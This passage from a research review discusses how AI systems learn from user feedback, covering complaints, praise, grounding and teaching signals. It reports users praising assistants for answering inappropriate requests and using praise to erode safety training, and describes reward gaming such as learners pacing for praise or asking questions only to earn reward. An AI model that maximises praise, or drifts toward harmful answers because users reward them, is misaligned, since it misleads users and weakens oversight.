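Liu and colleagues doubt that the wording of complaints is a reliable source of improvement. They took requests that had drawn complaints in WildChat and in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a similar collection from Chatbot Arena, and had GPT-4o-mini write two new answers to each. It wrote one with the complaint in view and the other from scratch. They then trained two older models to imitate 20,000 answers of one kind or the other. These are the results with WildChat:

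| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna-7B | MT-Bench, Mistral-7B | WildBench, Vicuna-7B | WildBench, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Answers written from scratch | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Answers written using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Complaints helped on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions written by researchers, but hurt results on the longer and harder requests in WildBench. With LMSYS-Chat-1M, complaints also hurt results on WildBench, and on MT-Bench they helped only Vicuna.

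Liu and colleagues suggest that the WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants. A model trained on complaints learns to guess at wishes users have not expressed, which may make it worse at following detailed instructions.

#### Praise for answers to harmful requests

Liu and colleagues ignored the wording of users' replies and just reinforced answers that users praised while discouraging those they complained about. The results were mixed. With LMSYS-Chat-1M, Vicuna's MT-Bench score stayed at 6.09 and its WildBench score fell from 26.0 to 21.3.

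Praise can also reward the wrong behaviour. In both collections, requests that led to praise had slightly higher automatic toxicity scores on average than randomly chosen requests. Liu and colleagues read the conversations and found users praising the assistant for answering inappropriate requests instead of refusing. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, some users who were trying to get around the model's safety training used praise to encourage it to go further.

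Complaints could cause the same problem if users object to refusals. In Liu and colleagues' sample, refusals made up less than 3% of the answers users praised and less than 3% of those they complained about, so most complaints were about something else. But Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot by itself distinguish a reasonable objection from an attempt to steer the model towards harmful behaviour.

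#### The reply: automated judges miss the correction

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that complaints are useful but that the usual evaluations fail to show it. To build a test with known errors, they first took good answers to 500 difficult questions and had a language model damage each one in four ways: by swapping cause and effect, removing a crucial detail, replacing a name or number, or reversing a piece of logic. For example, removing one condition from a database command that deletes inactive users makes it delete all users.

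Two models then tried to improve the damaged answers, with different amounts of simulated feedback. The table shows how often they fixed the error.

| What the model was told | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| That the answer was wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What was wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

This is good evidence that the content of feedback matters, because the error stays the same and only the detail of the feedback changes. Even a bare "wrong" helped, and each added detail helped more. The weaker model improved the most, since it could find fewer of the errors on its own.

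Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,000 pieces of real feedback from recorded conversations. An automated check tested whether each new answer addressed the user's complaint. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded in 89% of cases when given the complaint and 70% without it. Qwen3-8B succeeded in 53% and 26%, respectively.

Yet when Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the two new answers directly, it usually chose the one written without the complaint. For answers by Gemini 3 Flash, it chose that version 55% of the time and the version written with the complaint 33% of the time, and it rated the rest as ties. Even when only the answer written with the complaint had fixed the problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose that answer in just 34% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen3-8B.

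Don-Yehiya and colleagues offer two explanations. Models that revise an answer without feedback tend to polish its style, which judges reward. Judges also tend to miss errors they could not have fixed themselves. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the test with known errors, it picked the corrected answer 88% of the time if it could repair the error unaided, but 72% of the time if it needed feedback.

#### How far the reply succeeds

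The evidence from the damaged answers is solid. Human annotators agreed closely with the automated check on these answers (kappa = 0.81), and the judge missed real corrections. When Gemini 3 Flash had written both versions, the judge chose the only repaired answer just 55% of the time.

The evidence from real conversations is much weaker, because agreement between the annotator and the automated check fell to a kappa of 0.24. The increases from 70% to 89% and from 26% to 53% were both measured with this check. It tests whether an answer addresses the complaint, which a model is bound to do more often when it has read the complaint, so the increases don't show that the answers became better overall. The same check also selected the cases in which the judge supposedly made a mistake, and in some of those the check may have been wrong instead. Don-Yehiya and colleagues could not resolve this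 with human comparisons, because the answers were too long and technical for annotators to compare reliably.

Liu and colleagues had already found part of this effect in LMSYS-Chat-1M. A reward model given only the original request preferred the complaint-based answer 19% of the time. Adding the complaint to its input raised this to 48%. Information about what the user wanted therefore removed most of the complaint-based answer's disadvantage, but did not make it the clear winner.

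A general bias against complaint-based answers cannot fully explain the training results, since the same GPT-4 judge favoured the models trained on complaints on MT-Bench and rated them lower on WildBench. The bias might be stronger on harder questions, where the judge is less able to spot a correction. To test this, researchers would have to train a model on complaints and then ask the users who complained whether the new answers are better. They can't do this with recorded conversations. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train any models, although they expect their findings to hold in training.

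### One user's wish or everybody's

Don-Yehiya and colleagues excluded feedback that would not apply to other people with the same question. In their example, a user asks for a pasta recipe and, after reading it, adds that it should be vegan. The assistant should comply, but a model that learns from the log should not conclude that everyone who asks for pasta wants it vegan. A language model classified only 48% of the feedback as applicable to other people, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of the classifications they checked.

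Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, point out that a single reply can mix both kinds of feedback. Their method splits each reply into parts and sorts them by their relation to the original request:

- **Fix:** something every good answer to the request needs, such as a correct fact or the length the user asked for.
- **Spec:** an optional refinement that suits this user or situation, such as an analogy with cooking.
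- **Null:** anything that offers no reliable lesson about the request, such as an unrelated request for a poem.

The method trains two small add-on modules for the same language model. One learns from the Fix parts, using a version of Kleine Buening and colleagues' word-by-word comparison, and changes the model's default answers. The other learns from the Spec parts. It reads the request and the first answer, then either leaves the answer alone or suggests a change. The method does not learn from Null parts, which made up 38% of the parts in real feedback.

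With real feedback and a 14-billion-parameter model, this raised the IFEval score by 3.8 points. The gain was about two points smaller when the Fix and Spec parts went through one module. On requests like those in the training data, the rate at which a reward model scored the new answers above the recorded ones rose by only about one point.

Li and colleagues also compared real users with simulated ones. They counted a reply as fully usable if it was about the answer, identified a fault, was specific and could be acted on. An AI annotator found such replies in 97% of tasks with simulated users, but in only 50% of tasks with real users. The difference was almost as large after the researchers matched the kinds of task. Methods that work with simulated complaints may therefore do much worse with real ones.

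### Polite replies to failure

Users don't always complain when something goes wrong. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied what happens when a model mistakes politeness for approval. Kongsilp ran 127 long simulations, some covering a year, in which a small language model worked by day and trained every night on the attempts a judge had accepted. This brings recorded feedback close to live training, because each night's training affects how the model behaves the next day and therefore how users react.

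In most runs, the model had to find and buy products in a simulated online shop. Its score started at about 13 out of 100. When the judge had access to the true outcome of each purchase, the score rose to 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own attempts, the score reached 55 after a week but fell to 27 by the end of the second.

Kongsilp then used a separate program as the judge, which saw the shopper's request and reaction but not what the model had bought. In one case the model bought nothing, and the shopper wrote, "That's perfectly fine, thank you so much for trying to help me!" The program gave this reaction the top score, so the model trained on its failure that night. In three of the five runs with this version of the program, the model trained on one to three such cases on the first night. Its scores in those runs fell to 3 or below the next day and never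 recovered.

A new version of the program first filtered out reactions that were not clear verdicts on the result. On recorded reactions, the share of failed attempts with polite reactions that it counted as successes fell from 15.8% to 1.0%. After two weeks, four of five runs scored between 53 and 60. But clear approval was rare, so the model learned from only about two attempts a day. After 60 days, those four runs had fallen to between 9 and 22. Kongsilp has no firm explanation for the decline. The shortage of clear approval may not be enough to explain it, because runs in an earlier experiment learned from even fewer attempts and kept their gains for two weeks.

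Across 97 two-week runs, those with a higher share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores (rank correlation −0.81). The correlation is partly circular, because a collapsed model produces little except failures. The first night gives cleaner evidence, since all runs started at about the same level. Of the 20 runs that learned from shoppers' reactions, seven learned from a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those finished with a score of 3 or below. Only one of the other 13 finished below 28, and it had never learned from anything.

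These numbers are weak evidence of how often the problem would occur with real users, because Kongsilp designed the shoppers and decided how polite they would be. The models were also very small. They mostly learned to complete a purchase at all, and a few bad examples could easily undo that skill.

### Users who cannot see the outcome

Reading a user's reaction more accurately doesn't help if the user is mistaken about the result. Kongsilp tested this with a customer-service simulation in which the agent changes bookings and orders in a database that the customer never sees. One customer asked the agent to cancel all their upcoming flights. The agent did not complete the task, but the customer thanked it and said that was all they needed. The program correctly recognized the thanks as sincere, so the failed conversation became a lesson.

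About 80% of the conversations that the model learned from in this way were failures, even though the customers had given thanks. Over 30 days, the share of test tasks that the larger of the two models completed fell from 23% to 4%. Learning from these failures may not explain the whole decline, because models that learned only from true successes also fell, to 13%. With three runs of each kind, the difference between 4% and 13% could have been due to chance. The clearest gap was in airline tasks, where the models that learned from true successes completed 35% and those that learned from customers' reactions completed 2%.

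Chat users can often check only part of a model's response. Somebody who asked for a 2,000-word essay can count the words but may not notice a false claim about history. If they miss it, any complaint will be about length, and they may thank the model for an essay that contains the false claim. A model that learns from such replies is likely to improve most at the things users can check.

Kongsilp suggests learning from what people do as well as what they say. A shopper may be polite in the conversation but give up and buy nothing, and a later return or cancelled booking can reveal a fault that the customer didn't notice during the conversation.

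## How feedback to a machine differs from conversation between adults

When a customer thanks a human shop assistant for trying, the assistant knows there was no sale and can ask whether to keep looking. Adults constantly check each other's meaning in this way, mostly without noticing. A system that learns from labels or logs cannot check what a person meant.

### How adults reach an understanding

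Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, compare conversation to a piano duet. Alan and Barbara have to play the same Mozart piece and match each other's tempo, volume and entrances. Before they can begin, they need common ground, which is what people in a conversation know they both understand. Each must have practised the piece and know that the other has too. Clark and Brennan add that people need to update their common ground moment by moment.

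A contribution to a conversation therefore requires both a speaker and a listener. According to Garden Patch's online notes on the chapter, the speaker first presents something, and the listener then gives evidence of having understood it, perhaps by paraphrasing it or taking the obvious next step. The contribution is incomplete until the listener gives that evidence.

Suppose an owner asks a helper to put away the good cups. If the helper says "OK" or repeats part of the request, that is an acknowledgement. If the helper asks "The ones with the gold rim?", that is a clarification. If the helper picks up the wrong cups and the owner says "No, I meant the blue ones", that is a repair, which corrects a misunderstanding.

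People adjust how much evidence they seek that they have been understood. Brennan, in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, describes Don and Michael arranging to meet at a restaurant. If Don will be at the bar anyway and it hardly matters when Michael arrives, Don needs less evidence that Michael has understood the plan. The medium also matters, because a speaker can notice a puzzled look within a second, while a letter expressing confusion takes days to arrive.

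### What a preference label leaves out

A colleague can ask why someone made a choice, but a reward model receives only a label recording it. The labeller gets no reply, and any effect of the choice appears later, in a model the labeller may never use. Labeller and model usually share no history, because a standard reward model treats each comparison separately and keeps no record of what the labeller meant by earlier ones. Nobody checks whether the label was understood. If labellers interpret "helpful" differently, as the research reviewed by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggests, a standard reward model handles their disagreement as random error.

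The people involved in labelling do develop some common ground with each other. The developers and data vendors in Lambert's account spend weeks settling what the instructions mean, and some projects ask labellers to write down their reasons. The model being trained is not involved in those discussions. The advantage for developers is that they can collect judgements from thousands of strangers in a form that fits a single formula, which they could not do with thousands of conversations.

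### Who repairs misunderstandings in a chat

A chat gives the user a reply and a short shared history, so it could work more like a conversation between adults. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) tested how far it does in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*. They compared logs of people talking to language models, taken from WildChat and Bing Chat, with MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations in which one crowd worker played the assistant for another. They used GPT-4o-mini to label the messages.

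| Share of that speaker's messages | Users with a language model | Language models | Users with a human assistant | Human assistants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 18% | – | 3% | – |
| Rewording the same request | 5% | – | 4% | – |
| Clarification | 6% | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Answering more than the user asked | 0% | 45% | – | 5% |

Users made repairs six times as often with language models as with a human assistant. They also asked 15.6 times as many follow-ups as the models did. In MultiWOZ, where the assistants were human, users asked 1.7 times as many as the assistants. Language models often acknowledged requests, which Shaikh and colleagues think gives users a false sense that the model has understood.

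The paper's statement that models clarify a third as often as humans is based on comparing models with their users. Human assistants also clarified in only 2% of their messages, so these data do not show that a person in the assistant's role would have clarified more often. The follow-up figures are better evidence of a difference between models and human assistants, although the follow-up label covers requests such as "Can you make it longer?", which an assistant has little reason to make.

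The 18% figure for repair is also uncertain, because it may have been switched with the figure for rewording. Shaikh and colleagues report that 10.7% of sessions by returning WildChat users restarted a request from the previous half hour, and they describe this as higher than the rate of repair, which is hard to reconcile with a repair rate of 18%. Either way, repair and rewording together come to 23% with language models and 7% with a human assistant.

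The table's figures should be treated as rough for two further reasons. First, Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge that the three collections are hard to compare directly because their tasks differ. People in MultiWOZ had set tasks, while WildChat users could ask for anything, including things no assistant could do well. Second, the labels were imperfect. The researchers checked them against 108 hand-labelled messages, of which only seven were clarifications and ten were repairs.

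Users were more likely to signal a misunderstanding if their previous message had also signalled one. In WildChat, the chance rose from 12% at the start of a conversation to 30% after such a message, and in Bing Chat it rose from 8% to 32%. One misunderstanding may cause the next, but the same pattern would appear if some requests were simply harder than others.

#### A test of when to ask

Shaikh and colleagues also built RIFTS, a test of 1,740 opening requests from WildChat. For each request, a trained model had predicted how the user would react next, without seeing any answer. If the model predicted a misunderstanding or a need for clarification, the assistant had to ask for clarification to pass. If it predicted that the user would ask for more, the assistant had to ask a follow-up question. For the remaining requests, the assistant passed only if it did neither.

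Language models passed 23% of the time on average, below the 33% expected from choosing at random. They were right on 96% of the requests that needed no question, but on only about 2% of those that did. Adding an instruction to ask whenever the predictor forecast trouble raised a small Llama model's pass rate to 54%.

Some of the requests plainly call for a question, such as "I need to remove a heart" or a piece of code with no instructions, but others don't. An assistant can give a useful answer to "What causes tailbone pain?" and let the user add details, but the test counts this as a failure. The predictor used to build the test was also weak. Given one message that led to a certain kind of reaction and one that did not, it ranked them correctly 61% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. Shaikh and colleagues kept only requests it had predicted correctly, but the Llama model still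 had an advantage because its improvement relied on the same kind of predictor that had selected the requests.

The newest models tested, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are several generations old, so the results do not show how often current models ask questions. More capable models will not necessarily ask more, since more reasoning effort led to fewer questions in Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' tests.

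### Similar words, different meanings

People who talk to each other gradually start using more of the same words and phrasing. The findings of two studies from 2026 seem to conflict on whether this happens between people and language models.

Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured it in WildChat conversations in eight languages. For each feature of language, such as the use of a negative word, the score is

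P( reply has the feature | previous message has it ) − P( reply has the feature )

If 40% of a person's replies contain a negative word, but the share rises to 48% when they reply to messages that contain one, the score is 0.08. The table shows average scores in English.

| Who adapts to whom | Function words ("the", "not", "and") | Common nouns |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT to its users | 0.068 | 0.442 |
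| Users to ChatGPT | 0.035 | 0.141 |
| People to each other in everyday dialogues | 0.036 | 0.132 |
| People to each other in technical support chats | 0.02 | 0.10 |

Users adapted to ChatGPT about as much as people adapt to one another. ChatGPT adapted far more than people do, and this imbalance appeared in all eight languages. Part of the score for nouns probably reflects the topic, since an answer to a request for a story is likely to contain the word "story". The logs come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the conversations between people are all in English.

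Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, used a game in which partners must agree on what to call things. Both partners see the same ten figures made of simple geometric shapes. One describes a figure, the other picks it out, and then they swap roles. Over 50 turns, each figure comes up five times. The researchers ran the game with two people, with two copies of GPT-5, and with one of each. They measured overlap, the share of words that two successive descriptions of the same figure had in common.

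| Pair | Correct choices, first to last round of figures | Words per description | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% to 93% | 20 to 6 | 0.23 to 0.43 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% to 99% | 58 to 56 | About twice that of two people by the end |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% to about 70% | About 30 at the end | 0.23 to 0.30 |

Two people soon settled on a shorthand for a figure, such as "the ice skater", while two copies of GPT-5 settled on long, geometric descriptions that hardly got shorter. Mixed pairs improved a little but stayed far behind. People often proposed a short name that GPT-5 did not take up. When GPT-5 described a figure to a person, it was no more likely to reuse its previous description if that description had worked than if it had failed.

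Jones and colleagues then told GPT-5 to use comparisons with familiar things and to shorten its descriptions as the game went on. With this prompt, pairs of a person and GPT-5 wrote messages as short as those of two people, and more than half of the participants paired with it thought it was a person. But these mixed pairs still chose correctly less often than two people and had fewer words in common. They conclude that partners also need to see the figures in similar ways.

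The successful AI pairs were two copies of the same model, which are bound to process the figures the same way. A game between two different models would show whether the difficulty is specific to people paired with machines or arises between any two partners who interpret images differently.

The studies by Jones and colleagues and by Blevins are compatible because they measure different things. Blevins's score rises when a reply repeats a word from the previous message. The game in Jones and colleagues' study requires partners to remember a name, know that it worked, and use it again on their own turn. A model can repeat many of a user's words without doing this, and the user may then think the model has understood more than it has.

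Shorthand matters for learning preferences because it changes the grounding function. If an owner and a helper call a certain arrangement of cushions "the Sunday look", the phrase stands for a whole course of action, but only between the two of them. A system that learns from logs of other people's conversations has no access to the history that gave the phrase its meaning.

### What people write when they teach

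In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) let people teach in whatever words they liked. They recruited 104 pairs for a game in which a learner steered a robot to collect coloured shapes. Each kind of shape added or subtracted points, but only the teacher could see how many. Each pair played ten levels with different objects. In each level, the learner played for eight seconds and then the teacher sent messages.

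Teachers gave evaluation, such as "Good job", in 63% of the levels, description, such as "I think Yellow is bad", in 34%, and instruction, such as "Top left would have been better", in 6%. Some levels contained more than one kind. Teachers used more description at first and moved towards evaluation as the learner improved.

The researchers built programs that learn from such messages. A program first estimates how positive the message is, then works out which objects it concerns. Evaluation concerns whatever the learner has just collected, an instruction concerns the objects the learner should have collected, and a description concerns the objects it names. The program then looks for values of the objects that explain the tone of all the messages so far:

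tone of message ≈ Σ (share of the message that concerns an object) × (value of that object)

Suppose the learner collects three pink squares and one yellow circle, and the teacher writes "Good job". The program gives three quarters of the credit to pink squares and one quarter to yellow circles, even if the yellow circle lost points. The teacher can avoid this mistake by naming what they liked, as in "Pink squares are good".

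One version of the program also treated a bare mention, such as "pink circles", as praise and assumed that anything the teacher did not mention was unimportant. Another version was a neural network trained on the recorded lessons. The researchers tested all three versions with live teachers and with recordings of the lessons between people. The scores are percentages of the best possible result.

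| Learner | Recorded lessons | Live teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Program that takes messages literally | 30.6 | 34.7 |
| Program that also considers what is left out | 38.2 | 42.8 |
| Neural network | 25.3 | 35.0 |
| Person | – | 44.3 |

When a program learns from a recording, the teacher's messages respond to another learner's mistakes, whereas a live teacher responds to the program's own. Programs with live teachers had no significant advantage across the whole game, but they improved significantly faster from level to level (p = 0.02), which is consistent with the teacher's responses to the learner's behaviour helping. The comparison is useful evidence about the effect of those responses because both conditions used the same programs and the same kind of feedback. However, the teachers were different people recruited from a different site, which may account for part of the gap. The human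 learners also saw their own scores, which the programs did not.

In a separate test, Sumers and colleagues gave the programs one kind of message at a time, drawn from many teachers. The program that accounted for what teachers left out scored 58.2 with descriptions, 50.4 with evaluations and 31.7 with instructions. Teachers rarely gave instructions, and Sumers and colleagues suggest this is because the best set of objects is hard to specify in words.

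### When describing beats instructing

An instruction can still be the best thing to say. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, consider a guide who helps a tourist pick mushrooms. "Take the spotted red one" is ideal if the tourist is about to choose from the patch in front of them. "Blue ones are bad" may be less help in this patch, but it will still be useful in others. The value of a remark depends on H, the number of patches in which the tourist will act on it:

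value = (1/H) × reward in this patch + (1 − 1/H) × average reward in later patches

Suppose the instruction earns the tourist 2 points here and 0.5 on average elsewhere, while the description earns 1.5 here and 1 elsewhere. With one patch, the instruction is better, by 2 points to 1.5. With two patches, both average 1.25 points per patch. With four, the description is better, by an average of 1.13 to 0.88. *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar switch in simulations of the full game, with speakers using only descriptions once H was above 2.

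People also switched between instructions and descriptions. In one experiment, 99 participants each advised 28 tourists by choosing one or the other from menus. They preferred instructions when the tourist would visit only the patch on the screen, and descriptions when the tourist would go on to other patches. This helps explain why instructions were so rare in the robot game, where each lesson came between two different levels.

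A listener can infer from the kind of remark how far ahead the guide is thinking. If the guide gives an instruction, they are probably thinking about the current patch, so the listener should be careful about applying the advice elsewhere. A program that inferred both the guide's preferences and how far ahead the guide was thinking earned 0.94 points per later choice. A program that took the remarks literally earned 0.79, and two that assumed a fixed number of patches earned 0.83 and 0.91. Milli and Dragan found that a robot becomes too confident when it wrongly assumes a person is teaching. Sumers and colleagues present a remedy, which is to infer from the kind of remark how much the person meant to teach.

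A preference label, like an instruction, leaves its scope unstated. It marks which of two answers is better for one prompt, and the reward model must infer how far that preference applies to other prompts.

### Whether alignment requires language

In *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, LaCroix (2022) argues that robust value alignment requires language. Alignment is robust when the system's values are close enough to a person's for the stakes involved. LaCroix borrows from economics the distinction between a principal, who delegates a task, and an agent, who carries it out.

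1. Problems between principals and agents arise mainly because one has information that the other lacks.
2. Aligning an AI system with people's values has the same structure, with the system as the agent.
3. Value alignment is therefore mainly a problem of unequal information.
4. To solve such a problem, the parties need a way to transfer information, and harder problems need richer ways.
5. Robust alignment therefore needs a rich way to transfer information.
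6. Language is uniquely rich.
7. Robust alignment therefore needs language.

#### Is the problem mainly one of information?

LaCroix supports the first premise with two examples. In the first, a homeowner wants the best price for a house, and the estate agent wants a quick sale. If the owner knew everything the agent knows, the owner could write a contract that made getting the best price the agent's best option too, and their different values would cause no trouble. In the second, one player picks a number and the other has to guess it, and both win if the guess is right. The players want the same thing but will usually fail. Different values are therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for the problem.

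The contract works only if the owner can enforce it. If an estate agent could keep the house and ignore the courts, the owner's knowledge would not constrain the agent. A developer who can retrain a system or switch it off can enforce such a contract, but if the system could prevent that, information alone would not solve the problem. LaCroix accepts that a contract needs adequate rewards or penalties and that the economic model is idealized. This leaves a weaker premise, that unequal information can cause misalignment by itself and that removing it is part of any solution.

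The premise also requires a single, definite preference to transmit. People cannot transmit a preference they have not yet formed. In the household where one person cares about the rug and another does not, a robot could know exactly what each person wants and still have to decide whose wish to follow.

#### Can only language carry enough?

LaCroix calls the sixth premise perhaps the most contentious. The case for it rests on compositionality, the principle that a sentence's meaning depends on the meanings of its parts and how they fit together. People can therefore use a limited vocabulary to express an unlimited number of wishes, including ones nobody has expressed before. No known animal signalling system does this in the same way.

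This shows that language is richer than other natural ways of communicating, but other signals may still carry enough information. Without speaking, a person can single out one option from a million by giving twenty yes-or-no answers. The robot in Amin and colleagues' proof also didn't need the person to speak. It measured a hidden reward to any desired precision by offering bonuses and watching what the person did.

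LaCroix replies that behaviour is a poor substitute, because many reward functions fit the same behaviour and people do not always act in their best interests. But speaking is also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to words as well. The perverse owner could say the opposite of what they want, and we can rule this out only by assuming that people mean roughly what they say.

A better argument for language is that it can introduce something the system had not considered. If a robot's reward function has no term for cats, watching people walk around the rug cannot teach it about the cat sleeping there. Telling it "Mind the cat" may do so at once, provided the robot can learn what a cat is. LaCroix also points out that language is fast, which matters when the stakes are too high to wait for many observations. These arguments show that language is the most practical way to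 convey complicated wishes, but not that it is the only way. When discussing the limits of the economic model, LaCroix makes the weaker claim that language is at least highly effective, if not necessary.

LaCroix also denied that large language models count as linguistic, because they capture correlations between words without their meaning. Whether or not that is right, programmers now describe software in ordinary language and have a model build it, so people can tell a model what they want in words. This ability would not make such models aligned even if LaCroix's argument is sound, because LaCroix presents language as necessary for alignment but not sufficient.

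### Drawing out wishes through small choices

Language also has the drawback that users have to know what to say. Somebody who asks a model to build a recipe-sharing website may have views on logins, layouts and moderation that they would never think to mention. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) built a four-step system that asks about such details before any building starts.

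1. The system turns the user's short request into a tree of topics, such as the site's main functions and its design.
2. It takes one topic at a time and asks the user to select or rank options. The user can also answer that they don't care or don't know.
3. It summarizes what it has learned about the topic, adds this to a running record and revises the rest of the tree.
4. When no topics remain, a model uses the record to write a requirements document, which describes what the website should do.

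The summary and the running record restore some of what a preference label lacks, since each question can build on earlier answers.

To test the system, Zhou and colleagues wrote detailed requirements for 37 real websites. A language model played a non-expert user who had these requirements in mind but opened with a vague request. Another model then judged what share of the requirements appeared in the final document.

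| Model that wrote the document | Coding tool, no questions | Ordinary chat with the user | Small choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 50% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 57% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46% | 36% | 55% |

The paper's headline improvement of 54% is the relative gain from using small choices instead of ordinary chat with Gemini. With Claude, small choices improved on asking nothing by only two percentage points. Ordinary chat did worse than asking nothing for two of the three models, so more conversation does not by itself produce better understanding.

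In an experiment on the document's section about the website's core functions, restricting the questions to simple choices improved the score by 4.7%. The gain was 11.7% when the system also kept its tree of topics up to date, even with a smaller model doing the updating. The record of earlier answers seems to have helped at least as much as the form of the questions.

This result complicates the case for language. Users conveyed more by choosing than by chatting, but they could do so only because the system had put the options into words. They had to recognize which kind of moderation they wanted, without having to think of moderation themselves.

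#### Training the system to ask better questions

Zhou and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model to ask the questions. One version received a penalty for the share of questions the user answered with "don't care". Another also received rewards for how well its record and the final document matched the hidden requirements. The table shows the average share of requirements met.

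| Training | Gemini 2.5 Pro writes the document | GPT-5 writes the document |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 52.7% | 61.6% |
| Penalty for "don't care" | 53.6% | 62.9% |
| Penalty plus rewards for matching the requirements | 55.9% | 65.9% |

The model also learned to finish in fewer rounds. The version that used only the penalty is more interesting for real products, which have no list of the user's true requirements, but it gained only about one percentage point. This kind of penalty also rewards questions that users will answer even when the answers are uninformative, so a system may learn to ask questions just to earn the reward.

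The simulated users had complete, settled requirements to consult, which few people have when they start a project. Zhou and colleagues also hired one non-expert to use the system for ten websites, and the documents again came closer to the requirements as the questions went on. But the researchers also supplied those requirements, so the trial tested whether small choices can convey known requirements, not whether they help people work out what they want.

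## Praise, blame and what children learn from caregivers

The teachers in Sumers and colleagues' robot game most often wrote things like "Good job". Parents give their children the same kind of feedback. A learner can treat praise as a reward to collect as often as possible or as a message that the action was right, and these two readings can lead to very different behaviour.

### Praise as a reward and praise as a message

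Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, argue that praise and blame work better as messages than as ordinary rewards and punishments. Psychologists have often assumed instead that people learn from a scolding in the same way as they learn from the prick of a thorn. For example, suppose a father praises his daughter for sharing her toys. If she shares only to earn praise, she has no reason to share once he leaves. If she takes the praise as information, she may conclude that sharing leads to something she already wants, such as lasting friendships, or she may come to enjoy sharing for its own sake, and either way she will keep sharing when he isn't there.

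The argument depends on a distinction between reward and value. Reward is what an experience is worth in itself, while the value of an action includes the rewards it leads to later. Opening a jar of honey isn't rewarding in itself, but it has value because it leads to the honey. So praising a child for opening an unfamiliar jar gives the child a reason to look inside.

If the learner treats praise as a reward, a teacher can easily encourage the wrong thing. Suppose an owner wants her dog to walk to a door three steps away. She praises every step towards the door, and each piece of praise is worth 1 point to the dog. The lesson ends when the dog reaches the door or has taken 20 steps.

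| What the dog does | Points if the owner only praises | Points if she also scolds each step back (−1) |
|---|---|---|
| Walks straight to the door | 3 | 3 |
| Steps forward and back ten times | 10 | 0 |

If an owner praises a dog for each step toward a door, a dog that wants as much praise as possible does better to pace back and forth than to walk straight there. Scolding removes this incentive only if each step back brings at least as much scolding as a step forward brings praise. If the dog can move in more than one direction, the owner would have to notice every detour and punish it by the right amount. A dog that took the praise as a message that the door was worth reaching would have no reason to pace.

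Ho and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment in which people trained virtual dogs to follow a path to a goal. Nearly all of the trainers rewarded steps along the way. Some of the dogs ran a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and they went back along the path to collect more rewards. People kept rewarding the repeated steps, so their feedback made sense as a message that a step was correct, but not as a reward for the dog to maximize.

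The experiment shows how people give praise, but the evidence on how children receive it is more indirect. In the 1950s and 1960s, researchers tried to use principles from animal conditioning to explain how children learn social behaviour. They had limited success, and the field moved on to studying learning by observation and instruction. That history is consistent with the idea that children take praise as a message, but there are other possible explanations for it.

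### Two algorithms that stopped adding up praise

TAMER, which W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, learns to predict the feedback a person would give for each action and then takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. It does not add up the praise it could receive later. In the example, it would predict 1 for a step forward and 0 for a step back, so it would walk to the door.

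TAMER has trouble when the teacher's standards change. An owner may praise a puppy the first time it sits and say nothing the hundredth time, and a program that predicts feedback will conclude that sitting has become a worse thing to do. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) presents an algorithm called COACH, which assumes that people judge an action relative to the learner's current behaviour. The technical name for this quantity is the advantage:

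A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q is the value of taking action a in situation s and then carrying on as usual, and V is the average value of the learner's usual behaviour in that situation. Suppose an untrained dog's usual behaviour is worth 0.5 and a trained dog's is worth 0.9.

| Action | Value | Feedback to the untrained dog | Feedback to the trained dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks straight to the door | 1.0 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
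| Wanders there slowly | 0.6 | +0.1 | −0.3 |
| Lies down | 0 | −0.5 | −0.9 |

These numbers reproduce three habits of human teachers, who praise larger improvements more, praise less as the learner gets better, and eventually criticize behaviour they once encouraged. The survey *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) describes evidence that feedback depends on the learner's performance in this way, gathered from people who watched good, average and bad behaviour and gave feedback on it.

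COACH adjusts the policy's parameters, θ, after each piece of feedback, f:

change in θ = α · f · ∇ log π(a | s)

The last term is the direction that makes the action more likely, and α sets the size of the adjustment. Praise therefore makes the action more likely and blame makes it less likely. Silence changes nothing, so the puppy that has learned to sit doesn't unlearn it when the praise stops.

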